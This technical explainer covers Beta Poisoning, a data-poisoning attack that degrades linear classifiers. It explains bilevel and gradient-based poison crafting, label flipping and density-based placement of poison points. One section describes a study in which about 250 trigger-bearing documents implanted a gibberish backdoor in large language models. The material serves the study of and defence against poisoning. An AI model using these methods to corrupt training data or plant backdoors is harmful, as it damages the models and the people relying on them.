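# Beta Poisoning: corrupting a classifier with training samples that maximise class likelihood

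## Poisoned training data: basic terms and the attacker's position

Beta Poisoning is an attack on machine learning classifiers, which are programs that sort inputs such as images or emails into classes. The attacker builds artificial examples, labels each with the wrong class and adds them to the classifier's training data. A classifier trained on this data makes many more mistakes. *The Hammer and the Nut* (Cinà, Biggio and colleagues, 2021) introduced the attack as an alternative to older methods that need far more computation. The name comes from the coefficients β (beta) that the attacker adjusts while building each example.

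### Classifiers and their training

A classifier learns from a training set, a collection of examples, each with a label that names its class. Each example is a list of numbers called features. Many of the experiments on Beta Poisoning use MNIST, a public collection of images of handwritten digits. Each 28-by-28-pixel image becomes a list of 784 brightness values between 0 and 1, and its label is the digit. Training means choosing the classifier's internal numbers, called parameters, so that its answers match the labels as closely as possible. The developer then measures accuracy, the share of correct answers, on a test set not used in training. This procedure assumes that the training examples resemble the inputs the classifier will later receive and that most of the labels are right.

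For a small picture of a linear classifier, imagine examples with only two features, so that each one is a dot on a sheet of paper. The zeros are blue dots towards the lower left and the fours are red dots towards the upper right. A linear classifier is a ruler that lies across the sheet: every dot on one side counts as a zero, every dot on the other side as a four. If some position of the ruler leaves no dot on the wrong side, the two classes are linearly separable. With 784 features the sheet becomes a space of 784 dimensions and the ruler a flat surface within it, but the arithmetic stays simple. The classifier multiplies each feature by a weight, sums the results and adds a constant:

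f(x) = w·x + b

A linear classifier assigns a point x to one class if its score f(x) is positive and to the other if it is negative. The boundary between the classes is straight, so shifting it to fit training points in one region also changes predictions elsewhere.

Usually many positions of the ruler would do, and training methods differ in which one they pick. A linear support vector machine (SVM) looks for the position with the widest empty strip on either side. Let the label y be +1 for one class and −1 for the other. The SVM then minimises

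½‖w‖² + C · Σ max(0, 1 − y·f(x)),

where the sum runs over all training points. Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025), in *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks*, write the same formula without the constant b. The product y·f(x) is positive when a point lies on its proper side. A point with a product of 2 costs nothing, a point with 0.5 sits inside the strip and costs 0.5, and a point on the wrong side with −1 costs 2. This cost is the hinge loss. The other term, ½‖w‖², keeps the weights small, and small weights mean a wide strip, since the strip extends 1/‖w‖ to each side of the boundary.

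Logistic regression uses the same score but turns it into a probability, 1/(1 + e^(−f(x))). A score of 0 gives 50% and a score of 2 gives 88%. It replaces the hinge loss with ln(1 + e^(−y·f(x))), which is about 0.13, 0.47 and 1.31 for the same three points. This loss never reaches zero, so every training point keeps some influence on the result, even if it is far on the correct side of the boundary. Both methods produce a flat boundary.

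The regularisation parameter C sets the balance between fitting the training points and keeping the weights small. With C = 1, the point on the wrong side in the example above adds 2 to the total that the SVM minimises. With C = 100 it adds 200, so much larger weights can lower the total if they bring that point closer to its correct side. The preference for small weights is the regularisation, so a larger C means weaker regularisation. Cinà and colleagues used C = 1 and C = 100 in their experiments. The parameter matters to an attacker because C gives false labels on planted points the same weight as correct labels.

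### Kinds of poisoning

Data poisoning is the deliberate corruption of training data to change how the trained model behaves. In evasion, the attacker instead leaves training alone and disguises an input to the trained model, for instance by putting stickers on a stop sign. A poisoning attacker may alter existing examples, change their labels or add new examples, but in Beta Poisoning the attacker only adds examples. Each added example, together with its label, is called a poison point, and the poisoning rate is the share of poison points in the final training set.

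*Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of more than 100 papers, sorts poisoning attacks by the attacker's goal, using the example of a classifier that tells stop signs from speed-limit signs. In an availability attack, also known as indiscriminate poisoning, the attacker wants to cause widespread errors that make the model unreliable. The poison points shift the decision boundary so that the classifier reads stop signs in general as speed-limit signs. In a targeted attack, the attacker wants the classifier to misread one particular stop sign, or a small set of them, and still read the others correctly. In a backdoor attack, the attacker plants training images of signs that bear a trigger, such as a yellow sticker, and the label "speed limit". The trained classifier then misreads any stop sign with the sticker but reads signs without it normally. A backdoor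 attacker must therefore act both before training and when the model is in use.

Writers use the word "integrity" in two senses. In the strict sense, which the survey adopts from computer security, an attacker violates integrity by getting malicious activity past the system while normal operation continues. Targeted and backdoor attacks fit this definition because they cause errors only on inputs the attacker chose. In the loose sense, any corruption of a model damages its integrity. *Defending Against Beta Poisoning Attacks in Machine Learning Models* (Gulciftci and Gursoy, 2025) uses the loose sense, giving degraded accuracy as an example of compromised integrity.

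Cinà and colleagues designed Beta Poisoning as an availability attack, and it harms integrity only in the loose sense. It uses no trigger and targets no particular input, so an attacker who wants one specific picture of a four misread could get that result only by luck.

A victim who tests the model on trustworthy data will notice a successful availability attack, because accuracy drops, but the same test won't reveal a good backdoor. According to the survey, this matters for outsourced training, where a client hands over data and receives a finished model. A dishonest trainer gains little from wrecking the accuracy, since the client would check it and refuse the model. Victims who train the model themselves can run the same check if they have some clean data, but it is less reliable if the test set comes from the same contaminated source as the training set.

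### What the attacker must know and be able to do

Security researchers classify attackers by how much they know about the target. A white-box attacker knows everything: the training data, the features, the learning algorithm and the trained parameters. Real attackers seldom know this much, but the assumption gives defenders a worst case to test against. In the survey, "black-box" covers both attackers who can only send inputs to the model and observe its answers, and attackers who gather similar data, train a substitute model, craft the attack against the substitute and hope it also works on the target. The 2021 paper also has a grey-box category for partial knowledge of any kind.

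To run Beta Poisoning, an attacker needs only surrogate data, which are labelled samples from the same source as the victim's, and knowledge of which features the victim uses, because the poison samples are constructed in that feature space. The attacker does not need the victim's training set or model, and does not train a substitute model. The earlier availability attacks that Cinà and colleagues chose for comparison are white-box methods, in which the attacker judges each candidate poison point by the model that training on it would produce (a "bilevel" problem). The attacker can run Beta Poisoning without knowing what type of classifier the victim uses, but the classifier should be linear for the attack to succeed.

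After obtaining the surrogate data, the attacker picks a target class, y_t, and a different class as the poison label, y_p. The poison points will lie in the target class's region of the data but carry the poison label. For example, if the classifier separates fours from zeros and the attacker picks four as the target class, the poison points are images that lie among the fours but are labelled "zero". An attacker with some knowledge of the application could choose the pair deliberately, but in the experiments it was chosen at random.

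The attacker must also keep every feature of a poison point between a lower and an upper bound. For normalised images, this means a brightness between 0 and 1. Without these bounds, a single "image" with a brightness of one million could move a linear classifier's decision boundary a long way, because the classifier multiplies features by weights. Any program that checks its input would reject such an image, whereas poison points within the bounds at least have the format of ordinary data.

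Beta Poisoning does not require access to the victim's training set, although descriptions of the attack often suggest that it does. The algorithm in the 2021 paper takes only the surrogate data, the target class, the feature limits and the number of existing samples to combine into each poison point. Gulciftci and Gursoy's restatement has the same inputs. In *Vulnerability of Machine Learning*, the doctoral thesis that grew out of this and related work, Cinà repeats that the attacker needs no access to the training set or, while crafting the points, to the target model. The confusion comes partly from the 2021 paper, whose notation section has the attacker collect a training set as well as surrogate data. Gulciftci and Gursoy also introduce poisoning as an attack in which someone "manipulates the training dataset", a common phrase that can easily be read as meaning that the attacker can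 edit the file directly.

The attacker must be able to add samples to the training set. For example, if a spam filter learns from incoming messages, anyone who can send email to the mailbox can add to its training data, even without being able to read the messages already there.

### How realistic the setting is

Attackers have used this power in practice. Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning*, describe how a group of extremists set out to poison Google's image search by submitting pictures of portable ovens on wheels tagged "Jewish baby strollers". The group needed no access to Google's stored data and no knowledge of how the search engine ranks images, and in that respect was in roughly the same position as a Beta Poisoning attacker.

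But the group wanted a particular result for a particular phrase, which is closer to a targeted attack than to a general loss of accuracy, and probably few genuine pictures carried that phrase. The 2021 paper cites Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from its conversations with users and began to post offensive messages in 2016. Microsoft switched it off, so the users caused a kind of denial of service, but they did so by teaching the chatbot things to say, not by raising a classifier's error rate. Both cases are good evidence that outsiders can get bad data into a learning system, but weak evidence that anyone has carried out an attack with the goal of Beta Poisoning.

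The amount of poison is a harder matter. For their comparison of computing times on MNIST, Cinà and colleagues generated 100 poison points for a training set of 400 clean images, a poisoning rate of 100/500, or 20%. With CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, they generated 75 for 300 clean images, again 20%. To reach a poisoning rate ρ in a training set with n clean examples, an attacker must add

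m = ρn / (1 − ρ)

points. At 20% this comes to one poison point for every four clean ones. That means 100 points against 400 images, which one person could submit in an afternoon, but 250,000 points against a million images.

The survey classifies poisoning rates of up to 10% as small and up to 30% as medium. Most of the Beta Poisoning researchers also worked on the survey, which argues that attacks are more realistic when they assume control over only a small part of the data. Developers who gather data from the open web or through crowdsourcing draw on many contributors, so one attacker will rarely supply a large share. A 20% poisoning rate is therefore a demanding assumption, though not an absurd one for a small system. In the experiments, the damage grew steadily as the poisoning rate rose, so an attacker with fewer points can still do some damage.

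The attacker's free choice of labels is, if anything, the bigger assumption. Some systems take labels from the people who supply the data, as when users tag their own photographs. But if the developer's staff assign the labels, they will label a poison point that resembles a four as a four, and the attacker will have added a correct example to the training set. Cinà and colleagues also point out in their 2024 overview that many mislabelled samples may make the victim suspicious.

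An attacker can poison training data without choosing the labels. In a scenario from the same overview, a company floods a customer with spam that mentions a competitor's name, until the customer's filter treats the name as a sign of spam and discards the competitor's real messages. The attacker doesn't have to assign labels because the messages really are spam, and the filter learns from them as spam. A Beta Poisoning attacker can't rely on correct labelling in this way, because the label has to contradict the content.

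The experiments also favour the attacker by giving it more labelled data than the victim, drawn at random from the same collection. For each pair of MNIST digits, the surrogate set held 1,000 images and the victim's set held 400. For each CIFAR-10 pair, the figures were 500 and 300. An attacker could easily get such data for street signs or handwritten digits, since public collections exist, but would have serious difficulty getting a bank's fraud records. Together, these conditions suggest that the attack is plausible only in a fairly narrow setting, where a modest linear classifier is trained on open contributions labelled by the contributors and similar data are easy to obtain.

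### Why a backdoor needs far fewer points

Some poisoning attacks need far less than 20% poisoned data. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, October 2025), a study by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, found that about 250 documents were enough to implant a backdoor in large language models of several sizes. The team trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, normally on about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, so larger models received more text. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training data. Each began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then several hundred random tokens. The team trained 72 models in total, including some extra runs with half or double the usual amount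 of text and three repetitions of everything.

The backdoor was meant to make a model produce gibberish after the trigger. The team measured this effect by comparing the perplexity of text the model generated with and without the trigger. Perplexity rises as text becomes less predictable, and an increase of 50 meant the text was visibly degraded. With 250 documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size, but 100 documents were not enough. For the model with 13 billion parameters, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

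A poisoning rate of 20% is 125,000 times that figure. One is a share of whole examples and the other a share of tokens, but converting the units would not close such a gap. The attacks also have different aims. In the terms set out above, the attack by Souly and colleagues is a backdoor that violates integrity in the strict sense, because the output is gibberish only after the trigger and stays normal otherwise. They call it a "denial-of-service" backdoor because the output is useless, which makes it sound like an availability attack.

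A linear SVM shows why this matters so much. Suppose there is a direction u in the space of features that the clean data never use. The corner pixels of MNIST images come close, as they are black in practically every picture. The attacker adds one poison point of length r in this direction, an image that is black except for a bright corner, and labels it +1. Leave out the constant b, as Peinemann and colleagues do, and split the weights into a part w₀ for everything the clean data use and an amount a along u. The scores of the clean points depend on w₀ alone. The quantity that training minimises therefore breaks into two independent parts: the original problem for w₀, and

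½a² + C · max(0, 1 − a·r)

for the poison point. If r is at least 1/√C, the minimum lies at a = 1/r. The poison point then gets a score of exactly 1, so the classifier has learned it perfectly, and every clean input keeps the score it had before. Now let B be the largest score, positive or negative, that the classifier gives to any clean input. Adding B times the poison point to an input raises its score by B, which is enough to carry any input to the positive side. The number of clean examples appears nowhere in this calculation. One poison point works as well against a million clean images as against 400.

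Peinemann and colleagues prove a more general version, in which the attacker picks a direction at random and the clean data may overlap with it slightly. If there are n clean points of length at most R, and the overlap (the cosine of the angle between a clean point and the chosen direction) is at most τ, then one poison point suffices with high probability when its length exceeds

½ (nτR + √(n²τ²R² + 4/C)).

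With no overlap, the required length shrinks to the 1/√C of the simple case. With some overlap, it grows with the size of the training set, so the attacker needs a longer poison point but still only one. Limits on the features like those in Beta Poisoning would often rule out such a long point, and also the trigger, which is B times as long. The proof concerns what is mathematically possible and does not address whether a defender would spot the point.

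An availability attack, which aims for a general loss of accuracy, has no unused direction to exploit, because it must cause errors on ordinary inputs and the training set is full of ordinary inputs with correct labels. Suppose that at one location in feature space, n clean points have the label −1 and m poison points have the label +1. For a score s between −1 and 1, their joint hinge loss is n(1 + s) + m(1 − s). If m is smaller than n, the loss falls as s falls, so training favours the correct label. A model flexible enough to fit each location separately would therefore go wrong only where poison points outnumber clean ones. A linear classifier can't do this, so a minority of poison points can seriously damage it. But every clean point still adds to the loss, and the feature limits cap how much each poison point can contribute. If the clean data grow tenfold, the attacker needs roughly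 ten times as many poison points for the same effect. The poisoning rate is therefore the natural measure of an availability attack, whereas a backdoor is measured by the number of poison points.

It is less certain how far the linear case explains the language models, because Peinemann and colleagues cover linear models and one family of neural networks, but not the transformer networks on which language models run. The experiments do fit the explanation, since a model can learn little from clean text about what should follow a trigger phrase that hardly occurs there. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned finished models (trained them further on a smaller set of examples), raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the success of a backdoor. But in a separate test with a backdoor that switched the model's language from English to German, long further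 training on clean text slowly weakened the effect. The team did not test whether a backdoor planted in the initial training survives the safety training that a commercial model goes through before release.

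## The exact optimisation problem and label flipping

An availability attacker must add many poison points, so each one should do as much damage as possible. The attacker could search for the best position by trial and error: place a point, train a classifier with it, measure the loss on clean data, move the point and repeat. The bilevel problem describes this search mathematically. From 2012, researchers found several ways to carry it out, most of them slow.

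### A training problem inside the attacker's problem

The attacker fixes the poison label y_p in advance and searches for the features x_p:

maximise L_val(θ*) over x_p,

where θ* minimises L_train(θ, x_p) over θ,

and x_lb ≤ x_p ≤ x_ub.

θ is all the parameters of the classifier, which are w and b for a linear classifier. L_train is the training loss, including the regularisation term, on the training set plus the poison point (x_p, y_p). L_val is the loss on validation data, which are clean, correctly labelled samples that the attacker keeps out of training. The last line gives the feature limits.

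The inner problem, which defines θ*, is ordinary training by a victim unaware of the attack. In the outer problem, the attacker tries to make the trained classifier perform badly on clean data. The poison point affects the validation loss only through θ*, so the attacker must train a classifier to evaluate each position. The two levels also conflict because, as Cinà and colleagues note in their survey, training lowers the loss while the attacker raises it, on data from the same source.

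A case with one feature can show this in numbers. Take two clean points at x = 1 with the label +1 and two at x = −1 with the label −1. Let the score be wx, and let training minimise ½w² + ½Σ(y − wx)². This squared error replaces the hinge loss only because it gives a formula for the answer. Without poison, w = 0.8. With one poison point at x_p, labelled −1, training gives

w* = (4 − x_p) / (5 + x_p²).

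A poison point at 1 lowers w to 0.5, and one at 3 lowers it to 0.07. If the point is beyond 4, w becomes negative and the classifier gets all four clean points wrong. If the feature may not exceed 1, the attacker can lower w only to 0.5, and the classifier still makes no mistakes. The best permitted position is the edge of the range farthest from the correct side.

SVMs and logistic regression have no such formula, so the attacker has to run a training algorithm to test each position of the point. Trying every combination of ten brightness levels across 784 pixels would take 10⁷⁸⁴ runs, so the attacker needs to know which way to move the point.

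### Moving a mislabelled sample uphill

In 2012 Biggio, Nelson and Laskov, in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, showed how to compute this direction for an SVM. Their method rests on the fact that the trained weights are a weighted sum of the training points,

w = Σ α_i y_i x_i,

where each α_i lies between 0 and C and measures how hard a point pulls on the boundary. Points well inside their own side have α = 0 and no influence. Points inside the empty strip or on the wrong side pull with the full force C. Points exactly on the edge of the strip have values in between.

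When the poison point moves a little, training must rebalance these forces so that the points on the edge stay on the edge. That requirement gives a set of linear equations, whose solution tells the attacker how the α values and the constant b will shift. From this the attacker can work out how the score of each validation sample will change, and so the slope of the validation loss. The whole procedure runs as follows:

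1. Copy a sample of the target class and give it the poison label.
2. Train the SVM with this point included.
3. Compute the direction in which the validation loss rises fastest.
4. Move the point a small, fixed distance in that direction.
5. Update the SVM solution, and repeat from step 3 until the loss barely changes.

The steps must be small because the equations hold only while no training point switches between the three groups. The method can also stall if the copied sample is too close to the class whose label it now carries, because its α may then drop to 0. The computed slope is proportional to that α, so it also becomes 0 and the point stops moving. With a linear classifier, the point may instead never stop, because the loss can keep rising as it moves away from the data. Biggio and colleagues therefore confined the point to a box, and in their two-dimensional demonstration it ended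 in a corner.

On MNIST, they trained linear SVMs with C = 1 on 100 images of two digits (7 and 1, 9 and 8, or 4 and 0) and used 500 more for validation. In their example runs, one poison point raised the error from 2–5% to 15–20%. The starting error already includes the effect of the mislabelled copy, so the increase came from moving it. As the poison points moved, they came to look more like the class they were labelled as. The foot of a 7 straightened until it resembled a 1, and a 4 picked up a ring of noise like a 0.

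With only 100 clean images, each training point has a lot of influence, so describing one bad image as a poisoning rate of 1% can make the result look more alarming than it is. When Biggio and colleagues added more points and averaged over repeated random draws, the error grew steadily with the share of poison but varied widely between runs. They optimised these points one after another, not jointly. They suggested that attackers who do not know the training data could use surrogate data.

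### One equation in place of the inner problem

The SVM calculation is a special case of a more general method. The slope of a smooth training loss is zero at its minimum, so the attacker can replace the instruction "minimise L_train" with the equation "the slope of L_train is zero". If the loss is convex (bowl-shaped), the two are equivalent, because only a minimum satisfies the equation. Mei and Zhu (2015), in *Using Machine Teaching to Identify Optimal Training-Set Attacks on Machine Learners*, used optimality conditions of this kind, the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, to reduce the two-level problem to a single level for a broad family of classifiers.

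In the one-feature example the equation is w(5 + x_p²) − 4 + x_p = 0. Differentiating it shows how the trained weight responds to the poison point:

dw/dx_p = −(1 + 2w·x_p) / (5 + x_p²).

At x_p = 1, where w = 0.5, the derivative of w with respect to x_p is −1/3. If the four clean points also serve as validation data and the loss is half the squared error, the validation loss is 2(1 − w)². Its derivative with respect to w is −2 at w = 0.5, so the attacker's slope with respect to x_p is (−2)(−1/3) = 2/3. Moving the poison point from 1 to 1.1 should raise the loss from 0.500 to about 0.567. Retraining with the point at 1.1 gives a loss of 0.568.

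With many parameters the denominator becomes a matrix H, called the Hessian, which records how the training loss curves in every direction. The slope is then

∇L_val = −M · H⁻¹ · g,

where M describes how moving the poison point tilts the training loss, and g how the validation loss changes with the parameters.

Mei and Zhu considered a different attacker, who alters existing samples as little as possible to steer the classifier towards chosen weights, for example to make alcohol content look like the only thing that matters for a wine's quality. In *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018) applied the method to logistic regression with the availability attacker's goal of maximising validation loss. The calculation no longer needs three groups of points, because the logistic loss is smooth and every sample contributes to H. A sample with predicted probability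 p contributes in proportion to C·p(1 − p), which is largest at the boundary and never reaches zero.

Demontis and colleagues tested the attacks on 500 MNIST images of eights and nines, with up to 125 poison points. Their algorithm usually needed about a hundred steps per point and tried up to 20 step lengths at each step. Each trial requires retraining the classifier, so one poison point can take up to 2,000 trainings. They found weakly regularised classifiers easier to poison than strongly regularised ones of the same type.

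### Why the cost grows so fast

H has one row and one column for each parameter, so a model with p parameters gives an H with p² entries, and inverting it by standard methods takes on the order of p³ operations. A linear classifier for MNIST has 785 parameters, so H has about 616,000 entries and inverting it takes roughly half a billion operations. CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 features, about four times as many, so inverting H takes about sixty times as many operations. For a neural network with 450,000 parameters, H would have 200 billion entries and fill about 800 gigabytes, and the attacker would need a new H at every step.

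For an SVM, the matrix to invert has about as many rows as there are training points on the edge of the margin, regardless of how many features the images have. That probably explains why logistic regression took far longer to attack than the SVM when Cinà and colleagues timed both attacks on CIFAR-10 in 2021.

They describe these attacks as solving the bilevel problem exactly, with computation that grows cubically with the number of parameters. Strictly speaking, only the gradient is exact, and following it leads to a local maximum that may not be the global one. Demontis and colleagues saw signs of this when poison points crafted against a substitute model sometimes did more damage than points crafted directly against the victim. They attribute this to the substitute's smoother loss, which leads to better local maxima.

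Finding the best possible attack is still out of reach in most cases. Mei and Zhu note that bilevel problems are NP-hard in general, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. *A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression* (Costa, Pinheiro and Schmidt, 2026) rewrites the logistic regression problem without approximation, leaving products of two variables as the only source of local optima that are not global. On eight datasets, this version let a general-purpose solver find, within a fixed time, a much tighter upper bound on the damage any attacker could do. Proving that a particular attack was the best possible remained difficult.

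### Cheaper ways to find the direction

The first way to reduce the computation is to avoid inverting H. The attacker needs only the product H⁻¹·g, which is the solution v of the linear system H·v = g. An iterative method called conjugate gradients can find v without computing H in full, because it uses only products of H with a vector, and each product can be approximated from two evaluations of the slope of the training loss. But the formula still assumes that training has reached the exact minimum. Developers of neural networks usually stop training well before that, and the loss of a neural network isn't convex.

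Muñoz-González, Paudice and colleagues (2017) dropped this assumption in *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization*. They treated training as a fixed number T of small updates. Their algorithm goes through the updates from last to first and adds up the poison point's influence on each one. Storing the parameters after every update would take too much memory for a large network, so the algorithm recovers earlier parameters by undoing each update in turn. The number of passes grows only in proportion to T, and between 60 and 200 updates were enough in their experiments.

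Back-gradient optimisation worked well against simple models. With 15% of the training data under the attacker's control, the error of two linear spam filters rose to as much as 30%, and that of a small neural network to 25%. The method also made it feasible to compute an attack on a deep convolutional network, a type of neural network designed for images, with more than 450,000 parameters. But ten poison points among 1,000 images of the digits 1, 5 and 6 barely increased the network's error, while ten points in the same setting raised the error of logistic regression from 2% to 4.3%. A year later, Demontis and colleagues still called efficient availability attacks on neural networks an open problem.

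*Generative Poisoning Attack Method Against Neural Networks* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2017) presents a method intended to produce poison points faster. The baseline changes each feature of a poison point slightly and measures the effect on the loss, which takes 784 measurements per step for an MNIST image. The new method instead trains a second network, an autoencoder, to output poison points. The autoencoder proposes a point, the target model takes one training step on it, and the resulting loss on clean data is used to adjust the autoencoder. With 1,000 clean samples to measure the loss, the time per poison point fell from 346 to 3.9 seconds on MNIST and from 3,448 to 14.4 seconds on CIFAR-10, where the new method was 239 times faster. With only ten clean samples on MNIST, the two methods took almost the same time.

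Accuracy on MNIST fell from 97% to 17% with the autoencoder and to 9% with the slower method, but these figures are not comparable with those for SVMs. Yang and colleagues updated an already trained model on the poison point alone, with no clean samples in the same step to pull the parameters back. Even the first poison point, before any optimisation, cut accuracy to about 70%. A victim who trains from scratch on a mixture of clean and poisoned data is much harder to harm. The attacker also still has to update the target model at every step. In *Poisoning Attacks with Generative Adversarial Nets*, Muñoz-González, Pfitzner and colleagues (2019) later added a component that keeps the generated points hard to detect. The survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) describes a training scheme that fixes the instability of alternating between generator and target.

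### Flipping labels at random

Label flipping is a much simpler attack that gives unmodified samples wrong labels. According to the survey by Cinà and colleagues, Biggio and co-workers proposed it before their gradient attack. In the version compared with Beta Poisoning, the attacker draws random samples from the surrogate data, flips their labels and adds them to the training set. This requires almost no computation and no knowledge of the victim's model.

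Flipping the labels of randomly chosen samples also does little damage. In the test with ones, fives and sixes, ten random flips raised the error of logistic regression only from 2% to 2.1%, far less than ten optimised points did. Some choices of samples do far more damage than others, but finding the best set is another NP-hard problem, and there are more than 10²⁰ ways to pick 20 samples out of 100. Xiao and colleagues developed approximations that make the choice faster.

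Cinà and colleagues attribute the weakness to where the flipped samples lie. A randomly drawn sample may be an outlier with few others nearby, so its false label conflicts with little of the correct data and may hardly change the classifier. This explanation is incomplete, because the gradient attack on a linear SVM may push its poison point into an empty corner and do great damage there. For a linear classifier, the effect also depends on how far the point lies on the wrong side of the boundary. In the one-feature example, a mislabelled sample at 0.2 lowers the weight from 0.8 to 0.75, while one at 1 lowers it to 0.5.

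By 2021 an availability attacker could thus choose between slow methods that place each point carefully and a fast one that places points at random. Attackers with a single target image had better options. In a feature collision, for instance, the attacker alters a poison image until a pretrained network represents it in almost the same way as the target image. This requires no retraining. Cinà and colleagues slightly overstated the gap when they wrote that no efficient heuristic of this kind existed for availability attacks. Xiao and colleagues had already worked on label flips, although their methods only select among existing samples and do not construct new ones. Gulciftci and Gursoy also attribute the appeal of heuristic attacks to the difficulty of the bilevel problem. Beta Poisoning drops the inner problem and rates each candidate position by the density of the target class there.

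## Choosing where to place a poison point with a density estimate

In place of the bilevel problem, a Beta Poisoning attacker solves a much simpler one:

maximise P(x_p | y_t) over x_p,

where x_lb ≤ x_p ≤ x_ub.

P(x_p | y_t) is the likelihood of the position x_p under the target class y_t. It is high where samples of that class lie close together. The attacker finds the position with the highest likelihood, gives the point there the poison label y_p and adds it to the training set. If the target class is four and the poison label is zero, the poison point is roughly the most typical four the attacker can construct, labelled "zero".

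This problem does not involve a classifier, the poison label, or samples from other classes, so an attacker who targets the digit four would compute the same position whether the false label was zero or nine.

### The kernel density estimate

The attacker does not know the true distribution of the fours and has to estimate it from the surrogate data. Picture the fours once more as dots on a sheet of paper, and put a small heap of sand on each dot. Where the dots crowd together, the heaps overlap and the sand is deep. A kernel density estimate (KDE) is the depth of the sand at each position, and the kernel is the shape of a single heap. Cinà and colleagues use a Gaussian kernel, which has the shape of a bell curve:

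P(x_p | y_t) = (1/N) · Σ exp(−‖x_p − x‖² / h)

The sum runs over the N surrogate samples x that carry the label y_t. ‖x_p − x‖ is the ordinary (Euclidean) distance between the poison point and a sample, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences in each feature. The exponential turns this distance into a number between 0 and 1. It is 1 if the two points coincide, 0.37 if their squared distance equals h and 0.02 if their squared distance is four times h. The bandwidth h therefore sets how quickly this number falls with distance. Dividing by N turns the sum into an average.

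A proper probability density would also contain the factor 1/(πh)^(d/2), where d is the number of features, so that it integrates to 1. Omitting this constant doesn't move the maximum, because it scales P equally everywhere. It also avoids numerical overflow, because with 784 features and an h of 2.3, (πh)^(d/2) is about 10³³⁷, too large for a standard floating-point number.

The estimate takes little computation. A surrogate set of 1,000 images of two digits contains about 500 of the target class, so evaluating P once requires computing about 390,000 squared differences.

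Cinà and colleagues set the bandwidth h to the average distance between all pairs of target-class samples in the surrogate data. They took this rule from *Is Data Clustering in Adversarial Settings Secure?* (Biggio, Pillai and colleagues, 2013), which studies attacks on clustering, the automatic sorting of unlabelled data into groups. The attacker in that paper adds points between two groups so that the algorithm merges them. When each point belonged wholly to one group, the effect of adding a single point was too abrupt to guide the search, so Biggio and colleagues used a KDE to express membership by degrees. Extreme bandwidths would make these degrees useless, and they reported that a value near the average distance gave reasonable results. The paper's text reverses the effects of the two extremes. In its formula, a tiny h puts each point wholly in one group, and a huge h gives all points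 the same degrees of membership. The rule gave an h of about 2 on an artificial dataset and about 0.2 on malware data.

This is a rule of thumb from a different task. *A review of mean-shift algorithms for clustering* (Carreira-Perpiñán, 2015), which covers methods for finding the peaks of a KDE, warns that the best bandwidth for estimating a density may not be the best for clustering. The same caution applies to poisoning, because the attacker wants to cause damage rather than estimate the density accurately.

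### An example with four samples

Suppose the target class has four surrogate samples with two features each, at the corners of a square, (1,1), (3,1), (1,3) and (3,3). Four of the six pairs are 2 apart and the two diagonal pairs are 2.828 apart, so the average distance h is 2.276.

The centre (2,2) has a squared distance of 2 from every sample. The estimate there is exp(−2/2.276) = 0.415. A corner such as (1,1) coincides with one sample, has a squared distance of 4 from two others and 8 from the last, which gives

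(1 + 2·exp(−4/2.276) + exp(−8/2.276)) / 4 = 0.344.

The centre wins, although no sample lies there. The attacker would place the poison point at (2,2).

With narrower heaps the result changes. At h = 1 the estimate falls to 0.135 at the centre and 0.259 at a corner, and the four highest points lie just inside the corners. The changeover comes at h = 2. In every direction, the curvature of the estimate at the centre is

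P · (2/h) · (2/h − 1),

which is negative, as it must be at a peak, only if h is greater than 2. The average-distance rule clears this threshold by a small margin. If the average also counted the zero distance between each sample and itself, h would be 1.707 and the centre would be a hollow. With hundreds of samples that detail makes practically no difference.

The choice of poison point depends on the units of the features, because the formula divides a squared distance by h, but the rule sets h to a plain distance. If all the coordinates are doubled, the samples lie at (2,2), (6,2), (2,6) and (6,6). The average distance doubles to 4.552, but the threshold quadruples to 8. The estimate is now 0.173 at the centre and 0.265 at a corner, so the attacker would choose a corner of the same square just because it was measured in smaller units. If Cinà and colleagues had left pixel values on their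 original scale of 0 to 255, their rule would have given an h 255 times too small to reproduce the same estimate.

### Why poison points gather near the class mean

The slope of the estimate shows where its peaks can lie. Write q(x) = exp(−‖x_p − x‖²/h) for the contribution of one sample. Differentiating P with respect to x_p gives

∇P = (2 / (N·h)) · Σ q(x) · (x − x_p).

Each sample pulls the poison point towards itself, and its weight q(x) shrinks with distance. At a peak the pulls cancel. Setting the slope to zero and rearranging gives

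x_p = Σ q(x)·x / Σ q(x).

A peak is thus a weighted mean of the target-class samples in which nearby samples count for more. The equation doesn't give x_p directly, since the weights depend on x_p, but one can search for a peak by starting anywhere, moving to the weighted mean computed there, and repeating. This is the mean-shift algorithm, which Carreira-Perpiñán traces to Fukunaga and Hostetler in 1975. With a Gaussian kernel, no step lowers the density, and the user needn't choose a step length. The procedure stops only where the slope is zero, and *A Note on the Convergence of the Gaussian Mean Shift Algorithm* (Nguyen, 2017) proves that this holds even if such points form a continuous ridge.

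In the four-sample example, a mean-shift search that starts at the corner (1,1) gives that corner a weight of 0.727, its two neighbours 0.125 each and the opposite corner 0.022. The first step moves to the weighted mean, (1.29, 1.29), and the next two reach (1.45, 1.45) and then (1.55, 1.55). Close to the centre, each step removes only about 12% of the remaining distance. Beta Poisoning maximises the same function, but uses gradient ascent on the coefficients β instead of mean-shift steps.

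The weights are all positive, so every peak lies inside the convex hull of the samples, the smallest region without dents that contains them all. If every sample is within the feature limits, every peak is too. The limits therefore don't affect the solution here, but they can determine it in the bilevel problem.

The bandwidth h controls how the weighted mean distributes weight among the samples. When h is very large, all the weights are nearly equal, and the only peak lies practically at the class mean. When h is very small, the nearest sample has nearly all the weight, so each sample becomes its own peak. A poison point at such a peak is a copy of an existing sample with a false label, which is ordinary label flipping. Increasing h between these extremes moves the attack from label flipping towards an average image.

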